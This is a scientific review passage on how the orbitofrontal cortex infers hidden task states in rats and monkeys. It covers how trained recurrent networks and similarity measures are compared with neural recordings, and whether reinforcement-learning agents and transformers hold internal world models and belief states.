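The two strategies differ most when a rat hears an offer that the previous block could not have contained. An offer of 80 microliters after a low block is possible only if the block has changed, so a rat that infers the block should immediately stop believing that it is in a low block. For a rat that compares offers with recent ones, the offer is only one of 60 terms in a sum. With the constants that Schiereck and colleagues used in their simulations (K = 5 and α = 0.15), it would change the value of the next offer by only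 about 1%. They call trials with such offers incongruent. After the first incongruent trial in a mixed block, the waiting times of expert rats no longer depended on whether the previous block had been low or high. In the rats' first 15 sessions with the blocks, waiting times still depended on the previous block after such a trial.

Schiereck and colleagues used probes to record 10,605 neurons in 42 rats, mainly in the lateral OFC. They summarized the activity with a statistical model that has one slow factor, which changes from trial to trial, and ten fast factors, which change within a trial. They fitted the model to the spikes alone. The slow factor carried information about the block in expert rats and, to a lesser degree, in naive rats, whose behavior showed no sign of inference. Decoding the block would therefore not have distinguished the two groups' strategies.

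The slow factor changed differently in expert and naive rats. In experts, it had different values after low and high blocks, and these converged abruptly after the first incongruent trial. In naive rats, it did not change abruptly and depended on the size of the previous offer, as it would if the activity followed recent rewards. A gradual drift in the experts would have been strong evidence against the claim that their OFC reflected inference.

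Individual neurons showed a similar difference. Some fired more in one type of block than in the other. After an incongruent trial that marked the end of the block they did not prefer, these neurons fired more in experts than in naive rats. The effect was modest (p = 0.036) and came from three of the nine groups that Schiereck and colleagues formed by sorting neurons by response timing. Such trials occur only once or twice in a session, so the researchers had to average over many animals and cannot show that OFC activity jumps this way in every expert.

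They also checked whether the jump was specific to the OFC. Decoders could identify the block about equally well from neurons in visual, olfactory and motor cortex. But of these, only the neurons in motor cortex responded differently to incongruent trials, perhaps because rats move more vigorously when they expect better rewards.

### Silencing the OFC slows the belief

To test whether the rats needed this activity, Schiereck and colleagues infused muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the lateral OFC of nine expert rats. The difference between waiting times in low and high blocks shrank. Early in a block, the rats waited about equally long in both types of block, but by the end a difference had appeared.

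The rats were slow to detect these blocks, which cannot be identified from a single offer. Each of the three small offers has a probability of 1/3 in a low block and 1/5 in a mixed one, so seeing one multiplies the odds of a low block by 5/3. If there is a 1 in 40 chance that the block has just changed, the odds start at 39 to 1 against a low block, and a rat needs eight small offers in a row before a low block becomes the better guess (ignoring later switches).

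Schiereck and colleagues reproduced the effect of the drug with a Bayesian model in which the updated belief sometimes fails to carry over to the next trial, so the old belief remains. If half of the updates are lost, the rat in the example needs about 16 offers instead of eight. Models with less accurate beliefs, or with more similar waiting costs for the different blocks, did not reproduce all the effects. The title of the later version of the paper, *The orbitofrontal cortex updates beliefs for state inference*, states the conclusion.

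This is good evidence that the OFC contributes to the update, but it fits earlier silencing results only partly. Vertechi and colleagues' mice went back to adding up rewards when their OFC was silenced. Schiereck and colleagues looked for a similar change in their rats and did not find one, since waiting times in mixed blocks still did not depend on previous offers. In the two-step task, rats with a silenced OFC used the latest outcome normally but were less influenced by older ones. Schiereck and colleagues' model shows the opposite pattern, keeping the older belief but losing the latest evidence. The methods also differ, because muscimol acts for a whole session, whereas the light in the two-step experiment silenced neurons only briefly. All three studies suggest that the OFC helps combine an old belief with new evidence, but their results differ on what remains without it.

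Schiereck and colleagues did not silence the OFC in naive rats, because the rats would have learned about the blocks before enough data could be collected. We therefore don't know whether the simpler strategy also depends on the OFC.

### Networks that wait like rats

Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), who also worked on the rat study, modeled the waiting task with networks in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*. They used two layers of gated units, one to represent the OFC and the other the striatum, and trained the networks on the task with the meta-RL method of Wang and colleagues.

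They also worked out how long an ideal player should wait for an offer R:

t* = λ (ln[R p] − ln[ρ λ])

The average delay λ is 2.5 seconds, p is the probability that the reward comes at all (0.8), and ρ is the average reward per second in the current block. If ρ is four times as high in a high block as in a low one, the ideal player waits 2.5 × ln 4 = 3.5 seconds less for the same offer.

Reward training alone did not produce this behavior. Networks that started with the full task, or that went through the same gradual training steps as the rats, either ignored the blocks or waited longer for 20 units in high blocks, the opposite of what rats do. Only networks that had first practiced simpler tasks waited less. These tasks required them to remember a number, count elapsed time, integrate a stimulus and infer a hidden state. Hocker and colleagues argue that animals also bring such skills to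 an experiment. Practice on irrelevant tasks did not help, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit.

Hocker and colleagues compared these networks only with the rats' behavior. The title of the later journal version, given in a New York University news item by Devitt as *Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks*, also refers to behavior rather than neurons. The 2024 version describes the activity inside 46 networks and offers it as a prediction for future recordings. Activity in the OFC layer settled at a point in low blocks, and at a point or along a line in high blocks. Mixed blocks had a saddle, a point that attracts activity from some directions and repels it in others.

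Schiereck and colleagues' recordings could help to test this. In a mixed block, several small offers sometimes come in a row by chance. Near a saddle, activity that has started to move toward the "low" pattern should tend to keep going, whereas a stable resting point would pull it back. But even if the recordings matched the network, that would not show that reward training creates such a state code, because the network was also trained to infer the block, with the correct answers supplied, first as a practice task and then as part of training on the full task.

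*Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), also combines animal behavior with network activity. Mice had to detect changes in a task where the context, and with it the meaning of what they sensed, shifted without warning. They adapted on the first trial after a shift, before rewards could have taught them about the new context, as expected if they were inferring the shift. Networks trained by reinforcement learning performed close to optimally, using a process in their recurrent activity that resembled Bayesian updating. Unlike Hocker and colleagues' networks, they learned this process from reward. The mice provided only behavior, so whether neurons in any part of the mouse brain change in the same way remains to be tested.

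### A network that chooses what to think about

Chen and colleagues directly compared a network with OFC recordings during choices between two options. Besides ordinary actions, the network can take "mental actions", each of which queries a separate module about one option and returns a noisy sample of that option's value. Each query slightly reduces the reward, so the network has to learn which option to consider next and when to stop and choose. They trained the network by meta-RL and kept its weights fixed during testing. They did not fit it to neurons, apart from adjusting the randomness of its choices to roughly match the noise in the data.

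An ideal player would track each option's estimated value and how certain that estimate is. In a similar task with snack foods, linear decoders could read both from the network's activity almost perfectly. The activity also changed as the ideal estimates do: considering an option shifted it along a direction specific to that option, and the shifts became smaller as samples accumulated, because each new sample changes a well-supported estimate less.

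Chen and colleagues first compared the network with recordings from macaques that had learned the values of a set of pictures and chose between two at a time. A decoder sorted the OFC activity at each moment into one of four value levels. During a single choice, the decoder's output alternated between the value of the picture the monkey would choose and the value of the other, as if the monkey considered each in turn. The network's activity alternated in the same way.

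A network that considered options at random would also alternate, so the timing of the alternations matters more. In both macaques and networks, the activity represented the chosen option more often than the unchosen one. Switches were more frequent on trials that ended in an error. They became less frequent as the value of the chosen option rose (regression coefficients of −0.21 in macaques and −0.62 in networks) and more frequent as the value of the unchosen option rose (0.32 and 0.18). The effects had the same direction in macaques and networks, but the unchosen option had the larger effect in macaques, while the chosen option's effect was more than three times as large in networks. The model would have failed if OFC activity had represented both values steadily or had alternated regardless of value.

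The other comparison used macaques that had to look directly at each option to judge its value and then pressed a lever. Chen and colleagues found two directions in OFC activity that together encoded the values of both options. The value of the option the monkey looked at first appeared first. The network showed the same order, but this was almost inevitable because it received no information about an option before sampling it, and the researchers had it sample each option for two steps.

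In both macaques and networks, the code for the first value rotated. When information about the second option arrived, the activity that encoded the first value moved to a new direction, and the second value appeared close to the first value's original direction. This could keep the two values separate. Suppose that the first option is worth 3, the second is worth 2, and each new value enters along the same axis. If the first value stayed there, the two would add up to 5, and the activity would no longer show which option was worth more. If the first value moves to another axis before the second arrives, the activity becomes (2, 3) and preserves both. The training target did not require this particular solution, so the rotation is better evidence for a similar mechanism than is the order in which the values appeared.

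In both macaque tasks, the monkeys had already learned the options' fixed values. The network was uncertain only because its samples were noisy. The comparison therefore concerns how the OFC handles values during deliberation and does not test whether the OFC tracks a hidden task state that changes from trial to trial.

Chen and colleagues also applied the model to human planning, using magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that neurons produce. People had to imagine moving through a loop of nine objects to work out what an offer was worth. When one trial started one object earlier in the loop than another, its brain activity went through a similar sequence after a constant delay. This pattern was at first limited to the hippocampus, but a week later it also appeared in the prefrontal cortex. The trained network queried the next object in the loop 97% of the time, and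 its activity showed the same kind of delay, of one time step. The network had to learn to go through the objects in order, but once it did, the delay was almost inevitable.

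## How much does a match between a network and a brain area prove?

In the comparisons so far, researchers chose what to look for. Chen and colleagues looked for alternation and rotation, and Kim and colleagues followed activity along a single direction. Other measures compare all of a network's activity with all of the recorded activity, without singling out a variable. Unlike a decoder, they show whether the network and the brain area organize the same trials in the same way.

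### Comparing patterns of activity

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers measure how far apart a network's activity patterns are for every pair of conditions, do the same for the brain area, and correlate the two lists of distances. They don't need to match individual units to neurons. Bénon and colleagues compared the 20 first cues this way.

In a reversal task where the good option is always rewarded and the other never is, the good option and the animal's choice define four types of trial, which form six pairs. Suppose one system's activity encodes only whether the trial was rewarded, another's only which option is good, and a third's only which option the animal chose. In each system, the distance between two trial types is 1 if the code differs between them and 0 if it doesn't.

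| Pair of trial types | Reward code | Good-option code | Choice code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewarded, A unrewarded | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A rewarded, B rewarded | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A rewarded, B unrewarded | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A unrewarded, B rewarded | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A unrewarded, B unrewarded | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B rewarded, B unrewarded | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distances for the reward code and the good-option code both average 2/3 and have a variance of 2/9. Their covariance is −1/9, so they correlate at −0.5, and RSA can tell the two codes apart. (The choice code also correlates at −0.5 with each of the others. With so few conditions, unrelated codes give −0.5 rather than 0.)

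Some task designs remove this difference. If an animal can choose only A, or if researchers analyze only choices of A, a reward always means that A is good. Only two trial types remain, and both codes place them a distance of 1 apart. The same happens in Babayan and colleagues' task with blocks of small and large rewards. Once the reward has arrived, its size matches the block type, so only activity before the reward can distinguish a code for reward size from a code for block type. An animal that rarely makes mistakes causes a different problem, because nearly all its trials are "A rewarded" or "B rewarded", and on those trials the good option is the chosen one.

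Even with all four trial types, the example cannot separate a belief from a memory of the last trial, because a memory of one trial is enough when rewards are certain, as with Zhang and colleagues' reservoir. To separate the two, an experimenter has to use uncertain rewards and sort trials by what happened earlier, for example by comparing failures on A that follow a run of rewards with failures on A that follow a run of failures.

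Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities instead of distances. After subtracting each unit's average activity, researchers multiply the activities on trials i and j unit by unit and add up the products to get K_ij. They calculate L_ij from the recorded neurons in the same way. Then

CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij L_ij²)

The CKA score is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. It is 0 for the reward code and the good-option code. CKA gives more weight to directions along which activity varies more, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) explains. A state code that accounts for little of the variance therefore barely affects the score.

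A moderate score can be misleading, because a network can get one just by making all trial types equally different from each other. Suppose a network has three equally active units, one each for choice, reward and the good option. Every pair of trial types then differs in exactly two units. All six distances are equal, so there is no variation for RSA to correlate. CKA, however, gives the network a score of 1/√3, or about 0.58, against the pure reward code, and the same score against each of the other two. A linear decoder would also read all three variables from it perfectly. A large random network comes close to this, which is one reason to compare a trained network with an untrained one, as Hennig and colleagues did.

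### Comparing how activity changes

Neither RSA nor CKA depends on the order of events. If researchers shuffled the time steps of the network and the recording in the same way, the scores would stay the same. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, compares the rules by which activity changes. Researchers first combine the activity at each moment with the activity at several earlier moments, which allows a linear equation to approximate quite complicated dynamics. They then fit a matrix A that predicts the next combined pattern from the current one, and compare the matrices of the two systems:

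d = min_C ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and C can be any rotation or reflection. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. A system that keeps a running total has A = 1, and one that loses a tenth of its total at each step has A = 0.9, so the distance between them is 0.1. Both systems could still follow the same path if each received the right inputs.

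Ostrow and colleagues compared Procrustes analysis with dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) on three noisy systems: one with two stable points, one with a line of stable points (a line attractor) and one with a single stable point. They adjusted the inputs so that the systems' average paths were indistinguishable. Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of activity patterns onto another and measures the remaining distance, could not separate the systems. A classifier that used the DSA distances separated them almost perfectly, because the noise on single trials revealed how each system reacts to a disturbance. The argument over whether monkeys store evidence for a reversal on a line attractor concerns this kind of difference.

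Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that DSA does not consider how inputs affect the dynamics. This matters for any comparison with recordings, because an animal in an experiment sees, hears and feels far more than the network receives. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes an extension that separates the effects of inputs from a system's own dynamics.

A more basic objection comes from Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*. They count two systems f and g as performing the same computation if a one-to-one relabeling h of their states satisfies

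h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

This condition has the same form as the first one in Mikulik and colleagues' two-way test. DSA instead searches through all rotations and reflections. Some of these do not correspond to any relabeling of states, so different systems can look alike. DSA can also miss equivalent systems, because many relabelings stretch or bend the space. Godara and colleagues demonstrated this second failure with ten versions of a simple equation and smoothly distorted copies of them. Their own method recognized the copies and DSA did not. But they gave their method a family of relabelings that included the correct one, and nobody knows of such a family for recordings from the OFC.

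### Many networks for one task

Even with a perfect measure of similarity, what a close match would prove depends on how many other networks would match equally well. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the unit type, network size and random starting weights. In one task, a network had to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three inputs was positive or negative. In another, it produced a sine wave, and in the third, it added up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

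They first compared the networks by canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions along which two sets of activity correlate most strongly. The networks grouped by type of unit and by activation function, the curve that relates a unit's input to its output. Some trained networks were more similar to an untrained network than to a trained one with a different activation function.

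The fixed points varied much less. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered pulses, with unstable points between them that directed activity from one to another. Nearly all types of network had this arrangement. However, the fixed points in the third task still depended on the activation function, and the researchers left out the few memory networks with an unusual number of fixed points.

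A poor match in geometry between a network and the OFC may show only that neurons differ from the network's units. A good match in fixed points is more meaningful, but almost any system that solved the task would produce one. Such a match supports the claim that the OFC solves the task, but it is little evidence of whether the OFC learned to do so from reward, from prediction or in some other way.

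Some tasks have more than one solution. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that networks trained on the same task reached a range of solutions, only some of which used the timing of oscillations. Among Hennig and colleagues' networks for the odor task without omissions, some had one fixed point and others had two.

The training signal can also affect the solution a network learns. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 250 units to judge whichever of two noisy signals a context cue indicated. Some networks learned from reward and others from correct answers, and training stopped at 95% accuracy in both cases. When the researchers then held the stimulus on for much longer than usual, activity in the networks trained on correct answers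 nearly always settled at a fixed point, while activity in those trained on reward often settled into a lasting oscillation, especially when the stimulus was ambiguous.

Kononov and colleagues suggest that the oscillations help the network combine evidence, but they did not test this by disrupting them. They also compared only one algorithm of each kind on closely related tasks. Larger starting weights made the oscillations much more common in the reward-trained networks, so reward alone does not explain them. Even so, the result bears on the other two studies, because Kim and colleagues' networks imitated a Bayesian teacher and Bénon and colleagues' networks received the correct expected values. We can't assume that networks trained on reward would have matched the recordings in the same way.

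### When the modeler's choices produce the match

The longest argument over this kind of inference concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire whenever an animal crosses a point on a regular triangular lattice. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues report that recurrent networks develop such cells when they learn path integration, which means tracking position from velocity, if firing rates cannot be negative. They also found that the trained networks fit recordings better than hand-designed models. These results could be taken to mean that animals have grid cells because they need path integration.

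Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most succeeded, but few had even one unit that passed a lenient test for a grid cell. Whether grids appeared depended on the output the networks were trained to produce. Networks trained to output coordinates, or simple bumps of activity around particular places, did not develop grids. Grids appeared when suppression surrounded each bump in a particular way, and the width of the bump then set the spacing of the grid. When the targets varied in size, as the firing fields of real place cells do, the networks tracked position just as accurately but did not develop grid cells.

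The rejoinder by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, describes three of the points in a reply from Sorscher's group: that their theory already covered these results, that grids survive changes in the width of the target, and that simple bumps can also produce grids with the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the reply tested widths of only 11 to 13 centimeters, while grids appeared and disappeared as the width varied from 8 to 20. They also found that when the new networks with simple bumps were trained without dropout, the random silencing of units during training, the grids disappeared but the networks still tracked position well. Both sides seem to accept that the targets shape the result. They disagree about whether those targets are a fair assumption about the brain or a way of building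 the grids into the model.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) reports grid cells in a network that could not integrate a path because it had no velocity input. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) is more favorable to the original claim and concludes that path-integrating networks naturally produce one module, a group of grid cells with a common spacing. Animals have several modules. A published referee report on the review criticizes such models for mixing two aims. A trained network can test a proposed function if we know the biological constraints, or help to identify the constraints if we know the function. When both are uncertain, a modeler can adjust one until the other seems right.

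Much of the OFC work avoids the most direct form of this problem. Hennig and colleagues, for instance, did not train their networks to output the beliefs they later decoded. The problem is clear, however, in a study of a neighboring area, the lateral prefrontal cortex. In *Learning to select actions shapes recurrent dynamics in the corticostriatal system*, Márton, Schultz and Averbeck (2020) found that activity in this area in monkeys formed two clusters, according to whether a sequence of eye movements ended in the upper or lower half of the screen. Their prefrontal network showed the same clusters, but they had trained it to report upper or lower through an output unit, so this part of the match is unsurprising.

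Schaeffer and colleagues do not reject all comparisons of this kind. They argue that any system that solves a task should represent the variables it needs somewhere in its population activity, whereas the tuning of single cells depends on many other constraints. The claim that the OFC has a state code is therefore safer than a claim about single-cell tuning. But it is safer because so many systems would have such a code, which also makes a match less informative about any one of them.

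They also suggest why a flawed network can predict recordings well. An earlier study had found that networks trained on position predicted activity in mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did, although such networks develop only one module of grid cells. Those predictions came from linear regression, which has more patterns to combine when the network's activity varies in more directions. The participation ratio measures the number of such directions, using the variance λ_r along each:

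(Σ_r λ_r)² / Σ_r λ_r²

The ratio is 1 for the pure reward code in the four-trial example and 3 for the network with three units, which predicts any of the codes perfectly. Across several types of network, those with a higher ratio predicted the mouse data better. Two other groups found a similar relationship for monkey vision and human hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues rightly call this evidence preliminary, since a correlation across a few networks can have other causes.

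### Backpropagation, gates and a million trials

Biologists have reason to object to how these networks learn. Most of the training algorithms trace errors back through time, and the substitute rule that Tsurumi and colleagues proposed has worked only for delays of a few steps. Researchers usually answer that training is only a way to find a network that performs the task. Márton and colleagues concede that biologists have not validated their training method, but they study activity within a block, while the weights stay fixed, and they think another method would probably not change their findings. The oscillations that Kononov and colleagues report make that less certain. Researchers who propose a theory of how the prefrontal cortex learns, as Wang and colleagues do, also cannot give the usual answer.

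Gated units are less of a problem. Hattori and colleagues and Battista and colleagues did not need them, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found similar fixed points in networks with and without gates. But when the task required adding up a signal, networks without gates stored the total along one direction, while gated networks spread it over many. Claims about how many dimensions the OFC uses should therefore not be based on a gated network.

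The amount of training is harder to defend. Márton and colleagues updated their networks 10,000 times, each time using ten blocks of at least eight correct trials, for a total of at least 800,000 correct trials, counting repeats. Their two monkeys trained for 92 and 103 days before the recordings and would have needed roughly 8,000 correct trials a day to match that. Wang and colleagues' volatility network was trained on eight million trials.

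Evolution and earlier experience have shaped an animal's brain, so one can argue that a network starting with random connections needs extra training to be comparable. Hocker and colleagues gave this argument some support by showing that practice on simpler tasks made their networks more like rats. Without such a test, the argument could justify any amount of training. The amount of training also affects the match. Ji-An and Mattar found that longer training brought networks' activity closer to the form expected of state inference, so a researcher who stops training earlier or later may reach a different conclusion about the same brain area.

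### Is the match specific to the orbitofrontal cortex?

In Márton and colleagues' task, monkeys had to find by trial and error which of eight sequences of three eye movements was correct. This hidden state stayed the same throughout a block. The model had a striatal network that output action values and a prefrontal network that chose actions. The researchers trained it on the monkeys' choices and on values they had estimated from those choices, and compared its activity with that of 479 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and 365 in the dorsal striatum.

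The canonical correlation between each network and its brain area, averaged over the ten best-matching directions, was 0.71 for the prefrontal cortex and 0.65 for the striatum. Training improved the match by a statistically clear margin, but the untrained networks already scored 0.59 and 0.56, more than four fifths of the final values. Márton and colleagues don't report how well each network matched the other area. One of their main findings, that the patterns for different sequences moved apart as a monkey learned the correct sequence, held in both areas and both networks.

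Other researchers assign similar networks to other brain areas. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* describes a meta-RL model in which one part represents the nucleus accumbens and associated regions, and the other represents the dorsomedial striatum and its associated regions. Kim and colleagues compared their networks with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and Lee and colleagues found an equally good case for the amygdala. All of these may be right. Tracking a hidden task state could involve a large circuit, and a network that performs the whole task might resemble every part of that circuit to some degree.

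Bénon and colleagues compared the same networks with several brain areas, and the OFC matched them better than its neighbors did. In their task, however, nothing carried over from one trial to the next, so the result concerns how the OFC combines cues into a value. For states that persist across trials, the better evidence of specificity involves no network. Vertechi and colleagues found that silencing the OFC impaired inference, while silencing the anterior cingulate cortex did not.

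### Controls that would make a match informative

A convincing comparison would start with rival networks that make the same choices: one trained on reward, one on correct answers, one on prediction, and a reservoir. Their activity should vary in about the same number of directions, so that none has an advantage in a regression. Researchers would record from the OFC and at least two other areas in the same animals and compare every network with every area. If the reward-trained network were the best match for both the OFC and the striatum, it would be a good model of the task but would provide little evidence about the OFC in particular.

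The scores should also be compared with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of an untrained network. The ceiling is the similarity between the same area in two different animals, since no model can reasonably do much better. If the ceiling for Márton and colleagues' prefrontal comparison were 0.80 (an invented figure), training would account for 0.12 of the 0.21 between floor and ceiling. Researchers should also report every training run, including failures, because a match that only a selected few networks achieve is weaker evidence than one that nearly all achieve.

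The choice of feature matters as much as the score. Suppose, again with invented figures, that activity oscillates in 90% of reward-trained networks and 30% of supervised ones. Finding the same oscillation in the OFC would triple the odds in favor of reward training. A feature that appears in 90% of both would not change the odds, however closely the recordings matched it. Predictions are therefore most useful when they differ between the candidate networks, and they count for more if researchers publish them before anyone has recorded the neurons. Hennig and colleagues' prediction about how long activity should take to settle after an odor, which distinguishes trained networks from reservoirs, meets both conditions.

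## What do these results suggest about world models inside trained AI systems?

A world model is internal structure that represents the states of an environment and how they change, and that the system uses. This definition makes three claims that each need separate evidence. First, a simple function can decode task states from the system's activity. Second, the activity that encodes the state changes as the environment's state does or, if the state is hidden, as a correct belief about it would. Third, the system's behavior depends on the activity that encodes the state, so changing that activity changes what the system does.

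Work on small networks and the OFC shows that successful decoding is not enough to establish that a system tracks beliefs or uses them. Decoding succeeded in Hennig and colleagues' reservoirs, whose activity did not change as beliefs do, and in the OFC of Schiereck and colleagues' naive rats, whose behavior showed no sign of inference. Kim and colleagues perturbed network activity directly, which provided evidence that the network uses its state code. Silencing the OFC provides weaker evidence of use because it removes everything the region does, not only the state code.

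### Recurrent agents and the beliefs they need

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied decoding in agents that learned to act. They trained recurrent networks to predict the discounted reward that would follow each possible action, and the agents mostly took the action with the highest predicted reward. In one task, an agent learns at the start of a long corridor whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and must remember this until it gets there.

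The researchers measured mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the network's activity reduces uncertainty about the belief. A corridor of length 50 has 102 combinations of position and treasure location. If all are equally common, identifying one takes log₂(102) = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The correlation between mutual information and reward was 0.82 in this task and 0.53 to 0.60 in four others, including one where an agent climbed a mountain knowing only its approximate altitude.

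These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither depended on the other. Mutual information also counts relationships that no simple decoder could find, and a network that stored its whole history would get a perfect score. The more informative experiment added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. As training went on, the networks' activity carried more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. A network that simply recorded the past would not have lost information selectively. Lambrechts and colleagues did not alter the networks' activity to test whether behavior changed, so their results support the claim that this information can be decoded from the activity, but not that the networks use it.

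### A plan inside a model-free agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues tested whether an agent uses the information it represents internally. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one bad push. It learned from reward over 250 million steps, without a built-in model of the game. Its three recurrent layers have the same 8 × 8 layout as the board and update three times before each move.

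For each square, linear decoders predicted from the agent's internal activity which direction the agent would next enter from and which direction it would next push a box off. They did much better than decoders that received only the picture of the board, so the agent had worked out most of the answer rather than leaving it to the decoder. The predictions for all squares usually traced a connected route, which Bush and colleagues interpret as a plan. When they made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of a level, the decoded plan came closer to what the agent eventually did.

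They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To change the agent's plan, they added the decoder's direction for "never enter" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route at the appropriate square. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels, against 27.8% when they added random directions of similar size. In levels where the aim was to make it push a box along the long route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was smaller in the first layer (56.2% against 31.5%).

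This is strong evidence that the agent's behavior depends on the decoded plan. The evidence that it models transitions is more qualitative. In some examples, the agent seemed to begin with a short but blocked route and replace it with a longer one that worked, as it would if it predicted the consequences of its pushes. But a Sokoban player sees the whole board, so the agent had no hidden task state to infer. The result shows that reward training can produce internal structure about the future, but not whether the same agent would track a belief about a hidden state.

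### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Most large language models are transformers, which process all the tokens (pieces of text) they have received in parallel. Each layer adds its results to a running total at every position, called the residual stream. A transformer does not pass a belief from one step to the next as a recurrent network can. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether transformers represent beliefs anyway.

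Their simplest example is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its three hidden states are "fixed 0", "fixed 1" and "random", named for the token that comes next. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. The "fixed 1" state always produces a 1 and the "random" state does so half the time, so the token came from "fixed 1" with probability 2/3. The random bit follows the fixed 1, and the fixed 0 follows the random bit, so the belief about the next state, in the order above, is (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the second token is also 1, it must have been the random bit, and the belief becomes (1, 0, 0). If it is 0, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

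Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, also called a simplex. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. The observer's belief starts at the center, moves to an edge after the first 1, and reaches a corner after the second. The belief geometry is the arrangement of all the points an ideal observer can reach.

The example also shows why a model that predicts only the next token needs more than the next token's probabilities. After the tokens 01, the belief is (0, 0, 1), and after 10 it is (1/2, 1/2, 0). In both cases, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A model that merged the two beliefs would make a worse prediction one step later. A network that predicts reward has to distinguish between some beliefs for the same reason.

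For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a noisier process called Mess3, also with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal, a pattern of triangles within triangles. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream to the probabilities of the three states reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

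A second process produced two random bits followed by a bit showing whether they differed. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). For this process, however, the regression worked well only on all layers combined, so examining the last layer alone would have missed the beliefs.

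These decoding results are unusually precise because the theory predicted a complicated shape before anyone looked for it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the transformer performs Bayesian updates.

### How a transformer arrives at a belief

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined this computation in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. A Bayesian observer combines each new token with the previous belief. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. The best it can do under this limit is roughly

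b_d = π + Σ_s (π T_s Tᵈ⁻ˢ − π)

Here π is the belief before any token, T_s updates it for the token at position s, and Tᵈ⁻ˢ accounts for state changes in the d − s steps since then. Each token shifts the belief as if there were no other tokens.

In transformers trained on Mess3, attention added one vector per earlier token, pointing toward a corner of the triangle, and the weight shrank by a constant factor with each step back. With a 15% chance of moving to each of the other two states, this factor should in theory be 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55, and the measured weights matched this value. The sums formed a different fractal from the belief geometry, and the next part of the network turned it into the correct one. The transformer therefore reaches the right beliefs without going through the steps of a Bayesian update. Because no single piece of activity carries the belief forward in such a system,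 the claim about transitions has to be about how the belief changes when a token arrives.

Real situations contain many hidden facts at once, and a belief about all their combinations takes far more numbers to represent than a separate belief about each fact. For five interacting agents with nine possible states each, the combined belief needs 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while five separate beliefs need 5 × 8 = 40. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers keep beliefs about independent processes separate. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this finding to agents that respond to one another. A linear decoder recovered the belief about each of two such agents with an R² of at least 0.992.

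Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the transformers use these beliefs to make predictions. They replaced the part of the activity that encoded the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. This closed about 98% of the gap between the model's original prediction and the one implied by the substituted belief. This kind of steering worked poorly for some of the processes they tried. In another experiment, they removed one agent's actions from the training data. Separate beliefs about each agent are then no longer enough, and an ideal observer needs about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The transformers' activity also spread over more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16. Hiding part of an interaction can therefore make it harder to represent, even though there is less to predict.

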